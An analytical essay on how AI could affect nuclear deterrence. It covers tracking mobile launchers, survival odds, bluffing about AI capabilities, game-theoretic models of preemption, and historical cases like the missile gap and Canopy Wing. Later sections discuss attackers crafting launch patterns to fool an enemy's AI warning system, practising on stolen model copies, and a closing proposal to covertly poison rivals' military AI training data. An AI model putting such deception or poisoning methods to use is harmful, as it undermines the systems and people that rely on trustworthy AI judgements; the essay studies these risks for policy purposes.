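An attacker who knows a launcher's exact position can still miss, because the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. If the launcher moves at speed *v* and the weapon arrives a time *t* after the attacker's last update, the launcher may be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, whose area is π(*vt*)². At 30 kilometres an hour it can travel 5 kilometres in ten minutes, so the attacker has to cover about 79 square kilometres. A weapon that destroys launchers up to 2 kilometres away covers about 13 square kilometres, so the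 attacker needs at least seven. If the weapon arrives after three minutes, the launcher is at most 1.5 kilometres away and one weapon is enough. Roads and terrain would shrink these areas.

Geist and Lohn report results from a more detailed RAND model, which also includes the limits of sensors and image processing. An attacker firing from a submarine ten minutes' flight away needs three W88 warheads, each with the force of 475,000 tonnes of TNT, to be confident of destroying one launcher, or five of the smaller 100,000-tonne W76 warheads. Attacking 100 launchers would therefore take 300 W88s or 500 W76s, even if the attacker knew where every launcher was at the moment of firing. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles launched from close by would need only one or two warheads per launcher. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might work, and a threat to use those is easier to believe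 than a nuclear threat.

AI could help to find a launcher, track it as it moves and steer the weapon at the end of its flight. It cannot make a distant missile arrive in three minutes, so an attacker would have to bring its weapons close, which the launchers' owner would probably notice. The attacker would then have only minutes to strike and would feel pressure to do so, while the owner might feel pressure to use its missiles before losing them. This is one argument for limits on basing such weapons near launchers. The model is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions, such as how fast the launchers drive.

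### The chance that something survives

Destroying every launcher is much harder than destroying one. Suppose state B has *n* launchers, and state A finds and destroys each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − *pⁿ*. With 100 launchers it comes to:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
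|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If the true figure is 97 per cent, A would almost certainly face retaliation, and B could safely stay calm. But if B believes it is 99.9 per cent, B thinks A has a 90 per cent chance of disarming it completely. The two figures differ by less than three percentage points per launcher, and B cannot measure the difference. Even A would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that its system was as good as B fears.

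The assumption of independence favours B. If A's failures share a cause, such as a faulty data link, A may destroy either all the launchers or none. Suppose A's whole system has a 97 per cent chance of working and otherwise fails completely. Each launcher faces the same risk as before, but the chance that any survive is now only 3 per cent. B can make A's failures more independent by varying its vehicles, routes and hiding places, and it can lower *p* with decoys.

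A also doesn't have to destroy every launcher if it can shoot down the missiles that remain. If A had a 97 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and each carried one missile, a defence that stopped nine missiles in ten would cut the chance of any getting through from 95 to 26 per cent. B may therefore find A's AI much more frightening if A is also building missile defences.

### What a frightened state might do

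*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike becomes worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy and *D* the damage that the attacker suffers if it doesn't. Leaving aside the cost of mounting the attack, the strike pays on average only if success is worth more than

*V* = (1 − π)*D*/π.

If A destroys each of 100 launchers with probability 97 per cent, π is about 5 per cent and success would have to be worth 20 times *D*. At 99.9 per cent, π is about 90 per cent and success would have to be worth only a tenth of *D*. So if B overrates A's AI, it will also overrate A's temptation to attack, even if A's leaders have never considered attacking.

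B might decide to strike first. Suppose B expects to lose 100 units if A attacks first, 80 if B attacks first, and nothing if neither attacks. Striking first then lowers B's expected loss only if B thinks A is more than 80 per cent likely to attack. Few leaders would be that sure in peacetime, but in a crisis each side's preparations can raise the other's estimate. If B trusted its second-strike force, it would have much less to gain by striking first.

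B could instead build more weapons. Against a system that destroys 99 per cent of launchers, it would need 299 launchers to restore a 95 per cent chance that one survives. A might regard the extra 199 as preparation for an attack. B could also plan to launch on warning, before A's weapons arrive, but then a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983 could start a war.

A state that fears losing its leaders as well as its missiles may want to be able to retaliate without those leaders. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union reportedly considered "Dead Hand", a fully automatic system that would have launched the surviving missiles if it could not contact the leadership. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviet Union seems to have chosen Perimetr instead, which would pass launch authority to field commanders but always required a human decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*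 (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

B might also attack the AI before it matures. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists poisoning data, disrupting supply chains and sabotaging training runs among a lagging state's options, and warns that direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war.

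Geist and Lohn think a system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that already does. A state whose forces were plainly obsolete would have little choice but to replace them or give way. If the threat is only plausible, the state's leaders may think they can still save their deterrent by acting quickly.

### Russian and Chinese reactions

Russia and China rely heavily on mobile launchers, and both appear to believe that the United States wants to use AI to threaten these launchers. The suspicion has some basis. In the late 1980s, American researchers on the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile launchers with B-2 bombers. More recently, the United States has wanted to track the launchers of minor nuclear powers. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia and China worry that tools built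 to do this could eventually endanger their own, more advanced missile forces.

Russia's investment in the silo-based Sarmat missile may be one result. Another is Status-6, now called Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target. Russia probably intended it to make its deterrent safer by providing a last resort for retaliation, but it alarmed Western observers, who saw it as a doomsday weapon.

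It is hard to tell how much of this is a reaction to AI. Poseidon is also a response to American missile defences, which worried Russia long before modern AI. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect China's arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, but China may have other reasons for expanding it. Russian opinion also varies. The one article that Geist and Lohn cite from the debate in Russia's military press calls the idea of disarming Russia with conventional weapons dubious.

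Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, draws on earlier work by Johnson to argue that an AI's effect on escalation depends less on what it can do than on what others think it is for. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as a continuous effort, in peace and war, using both military and other measures. Officials who think this way may see an American surveillance system as part of a campaign against Russia even if its owners consider it defensive. Zatsepina relies on doctrine and official statements, which don't show how Russian leaders would act in a particular crisis.

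### Whether the fear is exaggerated

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz doubts that AI will make mobile launchers easy to destroy. An attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the enemy tried to hide them. The underwater drones that might follow missile submarines have limited size, power and means of communication, so better algorithms would not be enough without advances in batteries and electronics.

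The political scientist James Fearon argues more broadly in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success. Such a strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole of it against a real enemy. The defender can also change what the attacker faces, for example by hiding nuclear weapons in the attacker's own country or on the seabed. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis.

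In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani stressed how certain an attacker would need to be. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could be fatal. A defender can also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Lalwani asked whether a president would really believe an AI that claimed to know "with 100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

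A president's doubts might not reassure China, however. Its leaders cannot hear the president's private conversations and may fear that an overconfident American leader would believe the AI's claim. The RAND analyst Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that decision-makers' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it.

Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to accept an unreliable AI to gain speed or endurance. Vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. This could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers, although Horowitz calls the general claim an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

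If Horowitz is right, overrating an enemy's AI can lead a state to misuse its own. B might automate its early warning because it fears that A's AI could destroy its missiles within minutes. It would then be accepting a risk of accident in response to a threat that doesn't exist. Secure forces protect against this only if the state that has them believes they are secure.

Several recent papers argue that the threat may become real. Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today but attributes this mainly to cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the enemy's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend only a tenth as much. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware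 tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to find submarines and launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop the missiles that survived.

The financial evidence supports a smaller saving. Pimpale examines two American launch companies, which spend roughly half to 70 per cent of their money on research and administration and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on the direct costs of products and services. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. A tenfold reduction would also require eliminating most of the direct costs. Pimpale expects AI to make components much cheaper too, but welding, materials and launches would still cost money.

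A faster pace of science could matter more than cheaper hardware. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, which would produce a century's worth of progress by 2040. Winter-Levy cites an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. At ten times the usual pace, 20 years of progress in detecting them would take two. Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold speedup as an illustration rather than a forecast, and few studies have yet measured how much AI speeds up science.

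Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is due to serve until late in the century. A state planning such a fleet has to guess what an enemy's AI will be able to do decades from now, and testing today's AI cannot disprove an exaggerated guess.

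A lead in AI would also threaten some states more than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, predicts that advanced AI will erode the deterrents of small nuclear powers and eventually perhaps Russia's. According to the essay, China could probably protect itself because it has its own AI industry. The essay also argues that finding and destroying weapons would probably not be enough without missile defences and other kinds of pressure.

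Horowitz and Fearon have the better case about existing forces, because the practical obstacles are well understood and no one has shown a way around all of them at once. Their case is weaker for the late 2030s if one state gains a long lead and its rivals cannot respond in time. A state may be right to prepare for that possibility, but it overrates the AI if it puts its missiles on alert now as though a capability that might exist in ten years already existed.

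### Counting on the enemy's fear

A's leaders may know that their AI could not find all of B's launchers but think that B believes it could. They might then demand a concession, hoping that B will give way. To judge this correctly, they need accurate estimates of both what the AI can do and what B believes it can do.

B's public alarm is a poor guide to how afraid B really is. Russian officers who want money for new missiles have a reason to exaggerate the American threat, and diplomats may do the same to win limits on American weapons. A could mistake these complaints for real fear. B might also have been afraid some years ago and quietly dealt with the problem since then by buying decoys or changing its patrol routes.

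B may doubt the AI and refuse A's demand. A must then either back down, which makes its next threat less believable, or fight without the advantage it pretended to have. B may also yield at first and learn the truth later, from a spy, a stolen copy of the model or the system's performance in another war. It would then have less reason to honor its concession and more reason to resist the next demand.

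The worst outcome for A is that B believes in the AI and attacks before A can use it. Suppose A gains 10 if B yields, loses 20 if B calls the bluff, and loses 1,000 if B strikes first. If A thinks there is an 86 per cent chance that B will yield and a 14 per cent chance that it will call the bluff, A expects an average gain of 5.8. Now suppose there is an 85 per cent chance that B yields, a 14 per cent chance that it calls the bluff and a 1 per cent chance that it strikes first. A should then expect an average loss of 4.3. A more convincing bluff doesn't solve the problem, because the fear that makes B more likely to yield may also make it more likely to strike.

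B may also believe the AI works and still refuse. Fearon argues that the outcome of a confrontation between nuclear states depends heavily on which side cares more and is willing to run the greater risk. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, and everyone knows it, but this hasn't given it any noticeable power to make North Korea give up its own. An AI whose abilities are in doubt might be even less persuasive, unless North Korea believed the AI left it no chance of retaliating.

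Little published research on AI appears to isolate this mistake. Most of the research concerns enemies who fear an AI or owners who trust one too much. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automation seemed to make nuclear threats more credible because it reduced human control. Those experiments concern whether a state would carry out a threat, and a state can be fully committed to using an AI that doesn't work. The best evidence about bluffing with an overrated capability therefore comes from older weapons.

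### Bluffs with missiles, defences and hidden stockpiles

After the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in October 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. In November 1958 he demanded that American, British and French troops leave West Berlin within six months. The Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Khrushchev's son Sergei later recalled that when he asked about the boast, his father replied that what mattered was that the Americans believed it.

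Many Americans believed the bluff, but it didn't get Western troops out of Berlin, as Khrushchev had wanted. The supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election and strengthened the case for a large American missile programme. American satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960 and later revealed how few launchers it had. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The exposure left Khrushchev visibly weaker, and many historians see this as one reason he sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

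A bluff about an AI might last longer than Khrushchev's bluff about missiles, because satellites could photograph missile sites but cannot show how accurate an AI is. The enemy would then also have longer to arm itself or plan a first strike. Khrushchev at least knew roughly how many missiles he had. An AI's owner may not know how good the AI is, and so might exaggerate the abilities of a system that is already worse than the owner thinks.

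The American missile defence tests of the 1980s were another kind of display. In 1993 the New York Times reported that officials had rigged a successful interception in June 1984, partly to make the Soviet Union spend heavily on a response. Congress's auditors reported in 1994 that there had been a plan to deceive Soviet observers. An explosive charge on the target would have imitated a hit if the interceptor passed close by. According to the auditors, the early interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and the Army dropped the plan before the June 1984 test. They also found that the Army had heated the target and turned it sideways, which made it easier for the interceptor to detect.

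Soviet designers responded to American missile defence plans by working on missiles that could defeat them. Russia has continued this approach, and Vladimir Putin promised in 2012 that its answer to American defences would be "effective and asymmetric". Exaggerating a defence can therefore leave its owner facing better weapons. We don't know how much the planned deception contributed to the Soviet response, since Soviet leaders had many other reasons to take the programme seriously.

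An enemy's sensors can observe an interception in space, and faking one is expensive. An AI's owner could stage a demonstration much more cheaply by choosing photographs that the system was sure to recognise. The enemy would know this and might ignore the result. The owner's legislators and allies might be easier to impress. If officials kept the trick secret, a leader could later rely on the system without knowing that others had exaggerated its abilities only to frighten an enemy.

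Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons had an even worse result. Iraq destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, many of them in secret and without adequate records. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about the American reaction to his refusal to admit inspectors. Iraq let inspectors return in late 2002 and denied having banned weapons. The American and British governments did not believe the denials and invaded in March 2003. Investigators later found no stockpiles. Historians disagree about how deliberate the ambiguity was and how much it influenced the decision to invade.

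Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so attacking it was much less risky than attacking a nuclear power. Inspectors could also visit factories and dig up buried equipment, but they might find nothing useful in a building full of computers. The case is most relevant to AI because Iraq may have meant its ambiguity for one enemy but alarmed another. If the United States hinted that AI could find North Korea's launchers, Russia and China would hear it too.

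### Why software is hard to display

A state can parade its missiles, test them where others can watch and let other states count them by satellite, but an AI doesn't change how the drones and computers that use it look from the outside. Pruet and colleagues point out that an important advance inside a small data centre may be almost impossible for an adversary to see. The papers in Kreps and colleagues' collection add that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets.

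Performance also depends on the target. A could invite observers to watch its AI find A's own launchers, but they would learn little about how well it finds launchers that look and behave differently. Showing B a list of where B's launchers were yesterday would be far more convincing. But B would then try to work out how A had found them and change whatever had given them away, so A would lose part of the advantage it had demonstrated.

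Such a list could also mislead B. If A can find only 30 per cent of B's 100 launchers, it will still find about 30 on an average day and can show B the positions of ten. A better test would let B choose ten launchers at random and ask A where they were. A system that finds 30 per cent of launchers would locate all ten only about six times in a million, while one that finds 97 per cent would do so 74 per cent of the time. Neither state would be likely to agree to this test, and even it could hardly distinguish a system that finds 97 per cent of launchers from one that finds 99.9 per cent, which is the difference that matters most to B.

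Economists and political scientists call an action a costly signal if it is worthwhile only for a state that has the quality it claims to have. Suppose being believed is worth *v* to A. A signal separates honest claims from bluffs if it costs a state with a working AI less than *v* and a state without one more than *v*. Speeches and videos fail this test because they cost both states almost nothing.

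A could buy surveillance satellites and base fast missiles near B's launchers, which would be a waste if its AI couldn't find the launchers. This would show that A believes in its AI, but A may be wrong, like the developers of the American targeting program whose confidence was 90 per cent and whose accuracy was about 25 per cent. It would also give B reason for alarm, since in RAND's model nearby weapons are the main threat to launchers. A less provocative signal would be to retire older weapons that a working AI would make unnecessary. A bluffing state would weaken itself by retiring them, although an overconfident one might do so too.

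In 1997, Fearon distinguished between signals that a state pays for in advance and public commitments that would hurt a leader who later backed down. A leader's televised promise to use an AI-guided strike is a commitment of this kind. It may convince B that A is determined to act, but B learns nothing from it about whether the strike would succeed.

Reassuring B is harder still, because a good system can give wrong answers on purpose. If A agreed to the same test to prove that its AI could not find B's launchers, and the AI got most of the answers wrong, B would learn nothing. A could reassure B more convincingly by keeping its fast missiles far from B's launchers, where B can check that they are out of range.

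## When an attacker is sure it can fool the AI

A state can also start a war because it underestimates an enemy's AI. Geist and Lohn describe an attacker that believes it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the enemy's AI will judge safe, even as the missiles approach. The pattern might resemble a series of tests that the AI has seen many times. To mislead an AI that advises on escalation, the attacker might have to move its forces in a certain pattern or release certain statements in a certain order.

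### How sure an attacker has to be

Suppose state B is thinking of attacking state A and hopes to fool A's warning system. Let *s* be the probability that the attack succeeds, *G* what B gains if it does, and *L* what B loses if it fails. On average B gains *sG* − (1 − *s*)*L*, which is greater than zero only if

*s* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If failure would do B 99 times as much harm as success would do it good, B must be more than 99 per cent sure of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If the ratio is 999 to one, B must be more than 99.9 per cent sure. The harm from losing several cities could easily be that many times greater than the most B could hope to gain.

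This assumes that B loses nothing by waiting. If B expects to lose *W* by waiting, perhaps because it thinks A will attack, the threshold falls to (*L* − *W*)/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 1, *L* = 99 and *W* = 50, B needs only a 49 per cent chance that the trick will work. A trick that is too unreliable to use in peacetime may therefore seem good enough in a crisis.

B has to fool every system that could raise the alarm. Suppose A has three independent systems and B has a 90 per cent chance of fooling each. The chance of fooling all three is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. To reach 99 per cent overall, B would need a chance of about 99.7 per cent against each system. If the three systems share a model or a data feed, one trick might fool them all, but B's chance of fooling them would still be only 90 per cent.

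Even then, B has only delayed the alarm. It must also destroy A's nuclear weapons, and A's submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack. If B has a 99 per cent chance of fooling the warning systems and then a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything A could retaliate with, its overall chance of success is about 94 per cent. Deceiving a warning system is therefore most tempting against a state that has few weapons or plans to launch its missiles before they are hit.

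### Why that confidence is hard to justify

The attacker cannot rehearse the deception on the defender's real system, but it can practise on a stolen copy or a substitute. If 299 simulated attacks all succeed, it can be 95 per cent sure that the trick works at least 99 per cent of the time on the system it practised on. But the defender may no longer be using the same version, and the attacker might not know, because militaries don't announce their updates.

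Suppose the trick works 99.9 per cent of the time on the version B studied but only half the time on a newer one. If B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A has updated the system, the overall chance of fooling it is 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 97.4 per cent. For that chance to stay above 99 per cent, B would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that A had not updated the system.

A may also have backups that B doesn't know about, such as an old radar whose operators report by telephone. And people may review the AI's output before A decides what to do. Just as Stanislav Petrov doubted an alarm in 1983, an officer could doubt a reassuring display if intercepted messages or an ally's warning pointed to an attack. A person may also notice something strange in a pattern that B designed so that a model would classify it as normal.

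An attacker who wants to corrupt the system from the inside also has to get into it. Lindsay (2019), a political scientist who studies cyber operations, considers it extremely difficult to gain remote access to a nuclear command system and control it without being noticed. A weapon that its owner keeps completely secret may also not work at all, because nobody has practiced using it under realistic conditions, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, a review of research on secret military capabilities.

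### Why an attacker may be sure anyway

Searching for a trick that works can produce false confidence. Suppose B's engineers try 1,000 patterns of launches, each of which would fool A's system 90 per cent of the time. They test each pattern in 20 simulated attacks with different weather and sensor noise. The chance that a pattern passes all 20 tests is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so around 120 patterns will pass. The engineers choose one of these, and B's leaders hear that it has never failed, although it will still fail one time in ten. Testing the chosen pattern many more times would reveal this, but a government in a crisis might not wait.

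Honest, competent engineers may still mislead their leaders. Researchers who design attacks against a known AI defence often beat it almost every time, so a team with a stolen copy of A's model could truthfully report near-perfect results. The leaders would have to ask how closely the copy matches the real system, and secrecy may prevent them from learning enough to ask. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes this secrecy in the United States. Only a few people may know about each secret weapon. Even in classified wargames, many players learn only that the weapon exists and that they should trust it to work, and one American wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust".

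Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report results from a series of wargames about a cyber weapon that could attack an enemy's nuclear command system. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly gave teams the cyber weapon, a similar weakness in their own command system, both or neither. They described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same words, saying that an attack would probably succeed and prevent nuclear launches, but that nobody knew for how long.

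In the more severe of two scenarios, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The weapon was used by 82 per cent of the teams that had only the weapon and 92 per cent of the teams that had both the weapon and the weakness, so fear of a similar attack did not deter them. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Only four of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces intended to do so without a cyber attack.

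Of the teams that had only the cyber weapon, 21 per cent included nuclear weapons in their plans, as did 11 per cent of the teams that had both the weapon and the weakness. No other team did. The weakness alone tended to make players more careful, and nearly half of the players in teams with only the weakness said it had restrained their use of nuclear weapons. Teams therefore acted boldly when they were uncertain about their own weapon, but cautiously when they were similarly uncertain about their own defences.

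Each group had roughly 29 teams, so 21 per cent is only about six, and the difference in nuclear use is less certain than the popularity of the cyber weapon. The researchers deliberately described an unusually powerful weapon, and players had only about three hours. The weapon blocked launch orders instead of deceiving an AI. Leaders might have less confidence in a trick against an AI because it sounds less definite, or more confidence because they could watch it succeed repeatedly on a copy of the AI.

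### An advantage that its owner cannot announce

If B really could blind A's warning system, it might prefer to threaten A instead of attacking. But A would want proof, and the proof would show A what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016). A nuclear missile still works after the enemy has seen it, so Soviet leaders could parade theirs through Moscow. But Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A vague threat would protect B's secret, but A couldn't tell it from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore think cyber operations are much better for winning a war than for deterring one.

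Tricks against an AI may partly avoid this problem. A patch often removes a software flaw, but a retrained model tends to keep similar weaknesses. If A couldn't fix the model before the crisis ended, B might be able to reveal the trick and still use it. But even without fixing the model, A can make the trick much less useful by no longer relying on the model, putting more officers on watch and turning to other sensors.

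As long as B stays silent, the two states judge their relative strength differently. B knows it does not have to back down, while A, unaware of the flaw in its deterrent, may stand firm for the same reason as before. Gartzke and Lindsay describe what could happen next in a crisis, depending on what A notices.

| What A notices | If B has compromised A's system | If B has not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War becomes more likely because only B knows that the balance has changed | Deterrence works normally |
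| Interference that it can't repair in time | A gives way, or launches while it still can | A does the same because of a bluff or a false alarm |
| Interference that it thinks it has repaired | The balance is restored, but A now knows B's hostile intentions | A becomes more hostile because of a mistake |

Many writers worry most about a state that discovers an attack on its command system and launches before it loses control. Gartzke and Lindsay reply that such a state has at least learned something true about its position and may choose to compromise. They consider an attack that nobody notices more dangerous. Alliances can add to the danger, since a small state may provoke a neighbour more freely if it doesn't know that its protector's deterrent has serious weaknesses.

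Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger when a strong cyber power confronts a much weaker nuclear state, as when the United States confronts North Korea. The stronger state could probably compromise the weaker one's command system, and it has good reason to try in case deterrence fails. The weaker state may go to the brink of war because it believes its weapons still work. These predictions come from a theory that assumes both sides would agree about the nuclear balance if there were no cyber attacks, which Gartzke and Lindsay admit is a strong assumption. If the two sides already disagree about what an AI can do, a secret attack on the AI might increase the disagreement or accidentally reduce it.

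### Why the two sides may find no deal

War is destructive, so two states should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives reasons why rational states sometimes fail to do so. One is that each state has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. A secret way of fooling an AI creates both problems.

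Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1, the winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each state 0.1. If both think that B would win with probability 0.6, B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war and will accept any share larger than that. A expects to lose 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and will concede up to that much. Any settlement that gives B between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

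Now suppose B believes it can fool A's AI and puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, so it will accept no less than 0.7. A doesn't know about the trick and puts B's chance at 0.4, so it will concede no more than 0.5. No settlement satisfies both. This happens whenever B's estimate exceeds A's by more than the combined cost of the war, and here the gap is 0.4 while the combined cost is 0.2.

B could try to close the gap by telling A about the trick. If A couldn't counter it, A would also put B's chance of winning at 0.8 and would concede up to 0.9. But if A can repair its system, B's chance falls to 0.4, and B can expect a settlement between 0.3 and 0.5. B expects 0.7 from attacking, so it keeps the trick secret. A might gladly compensate B for revealing the trick, but it cannot credibly promise to leave the flaw in place afterwards.

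B may also be wrong. If the trick doesn't work and B's real chance of winning is 0.4, B gets an average of 0.3 from war, less than the 0.5 that A would have conceded without a fight.

Nuclear weapons usually make a deal easier because they make war so destructive. If war would cost each state 0.5, B would settle for 0.3 and A would concede up to 0.9, even though they disagree about who would win. But a trick that seems to prevent retaliation also lowers the cost B expects. If B puts its own cost at 0.1, it again demands 0.7. A would still rather concede that much than fight, but it doesn't think it has to. A believes war would cost B 0.5 and bring it only 0.4, so it expects B to back down and accept nothing. B must then either give way or attack, even though both states would prefer a deal between 0.7 and 0.9 to war.

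### Canopy Wing

The United States may have had a secret of this kind in the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, an American programme called Canopy Wing aimed to disrupt the Soviet command system, including control of nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay list some of its alleged methods: electronically blocking Soviet communications just before an attack to prevent retaliation, short-circuiting equipment with microscopic carbon fibres, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. The simulated voices resemble today's deepfakes, although they were meant to fool people rather than AI.

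Blocking Soviet communications for a few hours would have achieved little on its own, because the Soviet Union would have restored them and expected an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore think the programme must have been part of a plan to destroy Soviet nuclear forces at the same time. The programme could also have worked only once, because if the United States had tried it and stopped short of a full attack, Soviet engineers would have learned what to fix.

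Green and Long use Canopy Wing as an example of a capability that was clearly worth hiding, because it would have been very valuable in a war and the weakness it exploited was apparently fairly easy for the Soviets to fix. They may have done so for their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The programme is known from documents that reached an East German intelligence officer, so the secret had leaked to a Soviet ally. An American planner who didn't know about the leak could have gone on trusting a weapon that no longer worked. However, the evidence about the programme is thin, and nothing suggests that any American leader took a risk because of it.

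Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and doubt that the enemy could counter it. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three reasons a state might reveal a secret weapon in a crisis: to avoid direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

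A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, while apparently feeding Soviet spies false technical details. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. In the 1960s the United States could also track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, but a spy ring told the Soviets, who developed countermeasures. The Americans needed years to regain some of that ability.

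B would find it hard to reveal a trick against A's AI the way the United States revealed stealth. A radar that fails to detect an aircraft records little that would help its owner, but when an AI model misreads a scene, its sensors may have recorded the whole event correctly. If B proved its power by telling A when it had fooled the system, A could find the recording, see what the model had missed and train the model on it.

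### When fooling the AI makes war less likely

Geist and Lohn argue that a state that is confident of fooling an enemy's tracking system can trust its second-strike force again, so it has less reason to build more missiles, launch them on warning or strike first. This confidence is much easier to justify than an attacker's, because a disguise that usually fails can still save a few weapons, while an attacker who wants to avoid retaliation needs its deception to work almost every time. Suppose B fears that A could destroy each of its 100 launchers with a probability of 99.9 per cent, which leaves only about a 10 per cent chance that any would survive. If B then develops a disguise that hides each launcher from A's AI just 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, A's chance of destroying each launcher falls to 0.95 × 99.9 per cent, or about 94.9 per cent. The chance that at least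 one survives rises to more than 99 per cent.

The launchers' chances of survival may not be independent, because one discovery could defeat every copy of the same disguise. If B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A has seen through the disguise completely, it should put a launcher's chance of survival at about 81 per cent, which is still eight times what it was without the disguise. B can raise that chance further by using several unrelated methods.

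Secrecy also causes the hider less trouble. B only has to make A doubt that it has found every launcher, and because A needs such a high chance of success, a small doubt may be enough. B could announce that it uses decoys and disguises, or let A discover an old one, without revealing its current methods. If A suspects nothing, however, the disguise makes B feel safer without deterring A. A may still attack because it believes its AI has found every launcher, and B will then retaliate with the ones it hid.

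Gartzke and Lindsay expect nuclear powers to realise gradually that an enemy may have compromised their systems, which they think could make governments more careful. Schneider and colleagues' wargames offer some support, since teams that knew about a weakness in their own command system used no nuclear weapons unless they also had a cyber weapon. But some of those teams took measures that make an accidental war more likely, such as letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or planning to automate retaliation so that an enemy could not block it. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy attacked only the command system.

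B may also trust a disguise that A has already seen through. B may then keep its launchers in a few places and cancel other protection, which makes a disarming strike easier. If the disguise works, B may feel free to provoke A in smaller ways because it no longer fears losing its deterrent. The disguise will also hide a launcher as it moves into position to fire, so A cannot easily tell whether B is protecting its forces or preparing to attack. Geist's 2023 argument that AI favours those who hide may therefore be right about the survival of nuclear forces, but better hiding does not make every crisis safer.

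### The case for and against covert poisoning

In a June 2025 article for West Point's Lieber Institute, US Army lawyer Aaron Conti proposed that the United States secretly poison the training data of its rivals' military AI. This could begin in peacetime, so the systems would already be unreliable when a war started. Conti argues that this would be cheap for the United States and expensive for a rival to detect and repair. The rival's drones might fail to recognise American equipment, and its commanders might hesitate or return to slower human judgement. Even if the rival kept using a corrupted system, it would perform worse.

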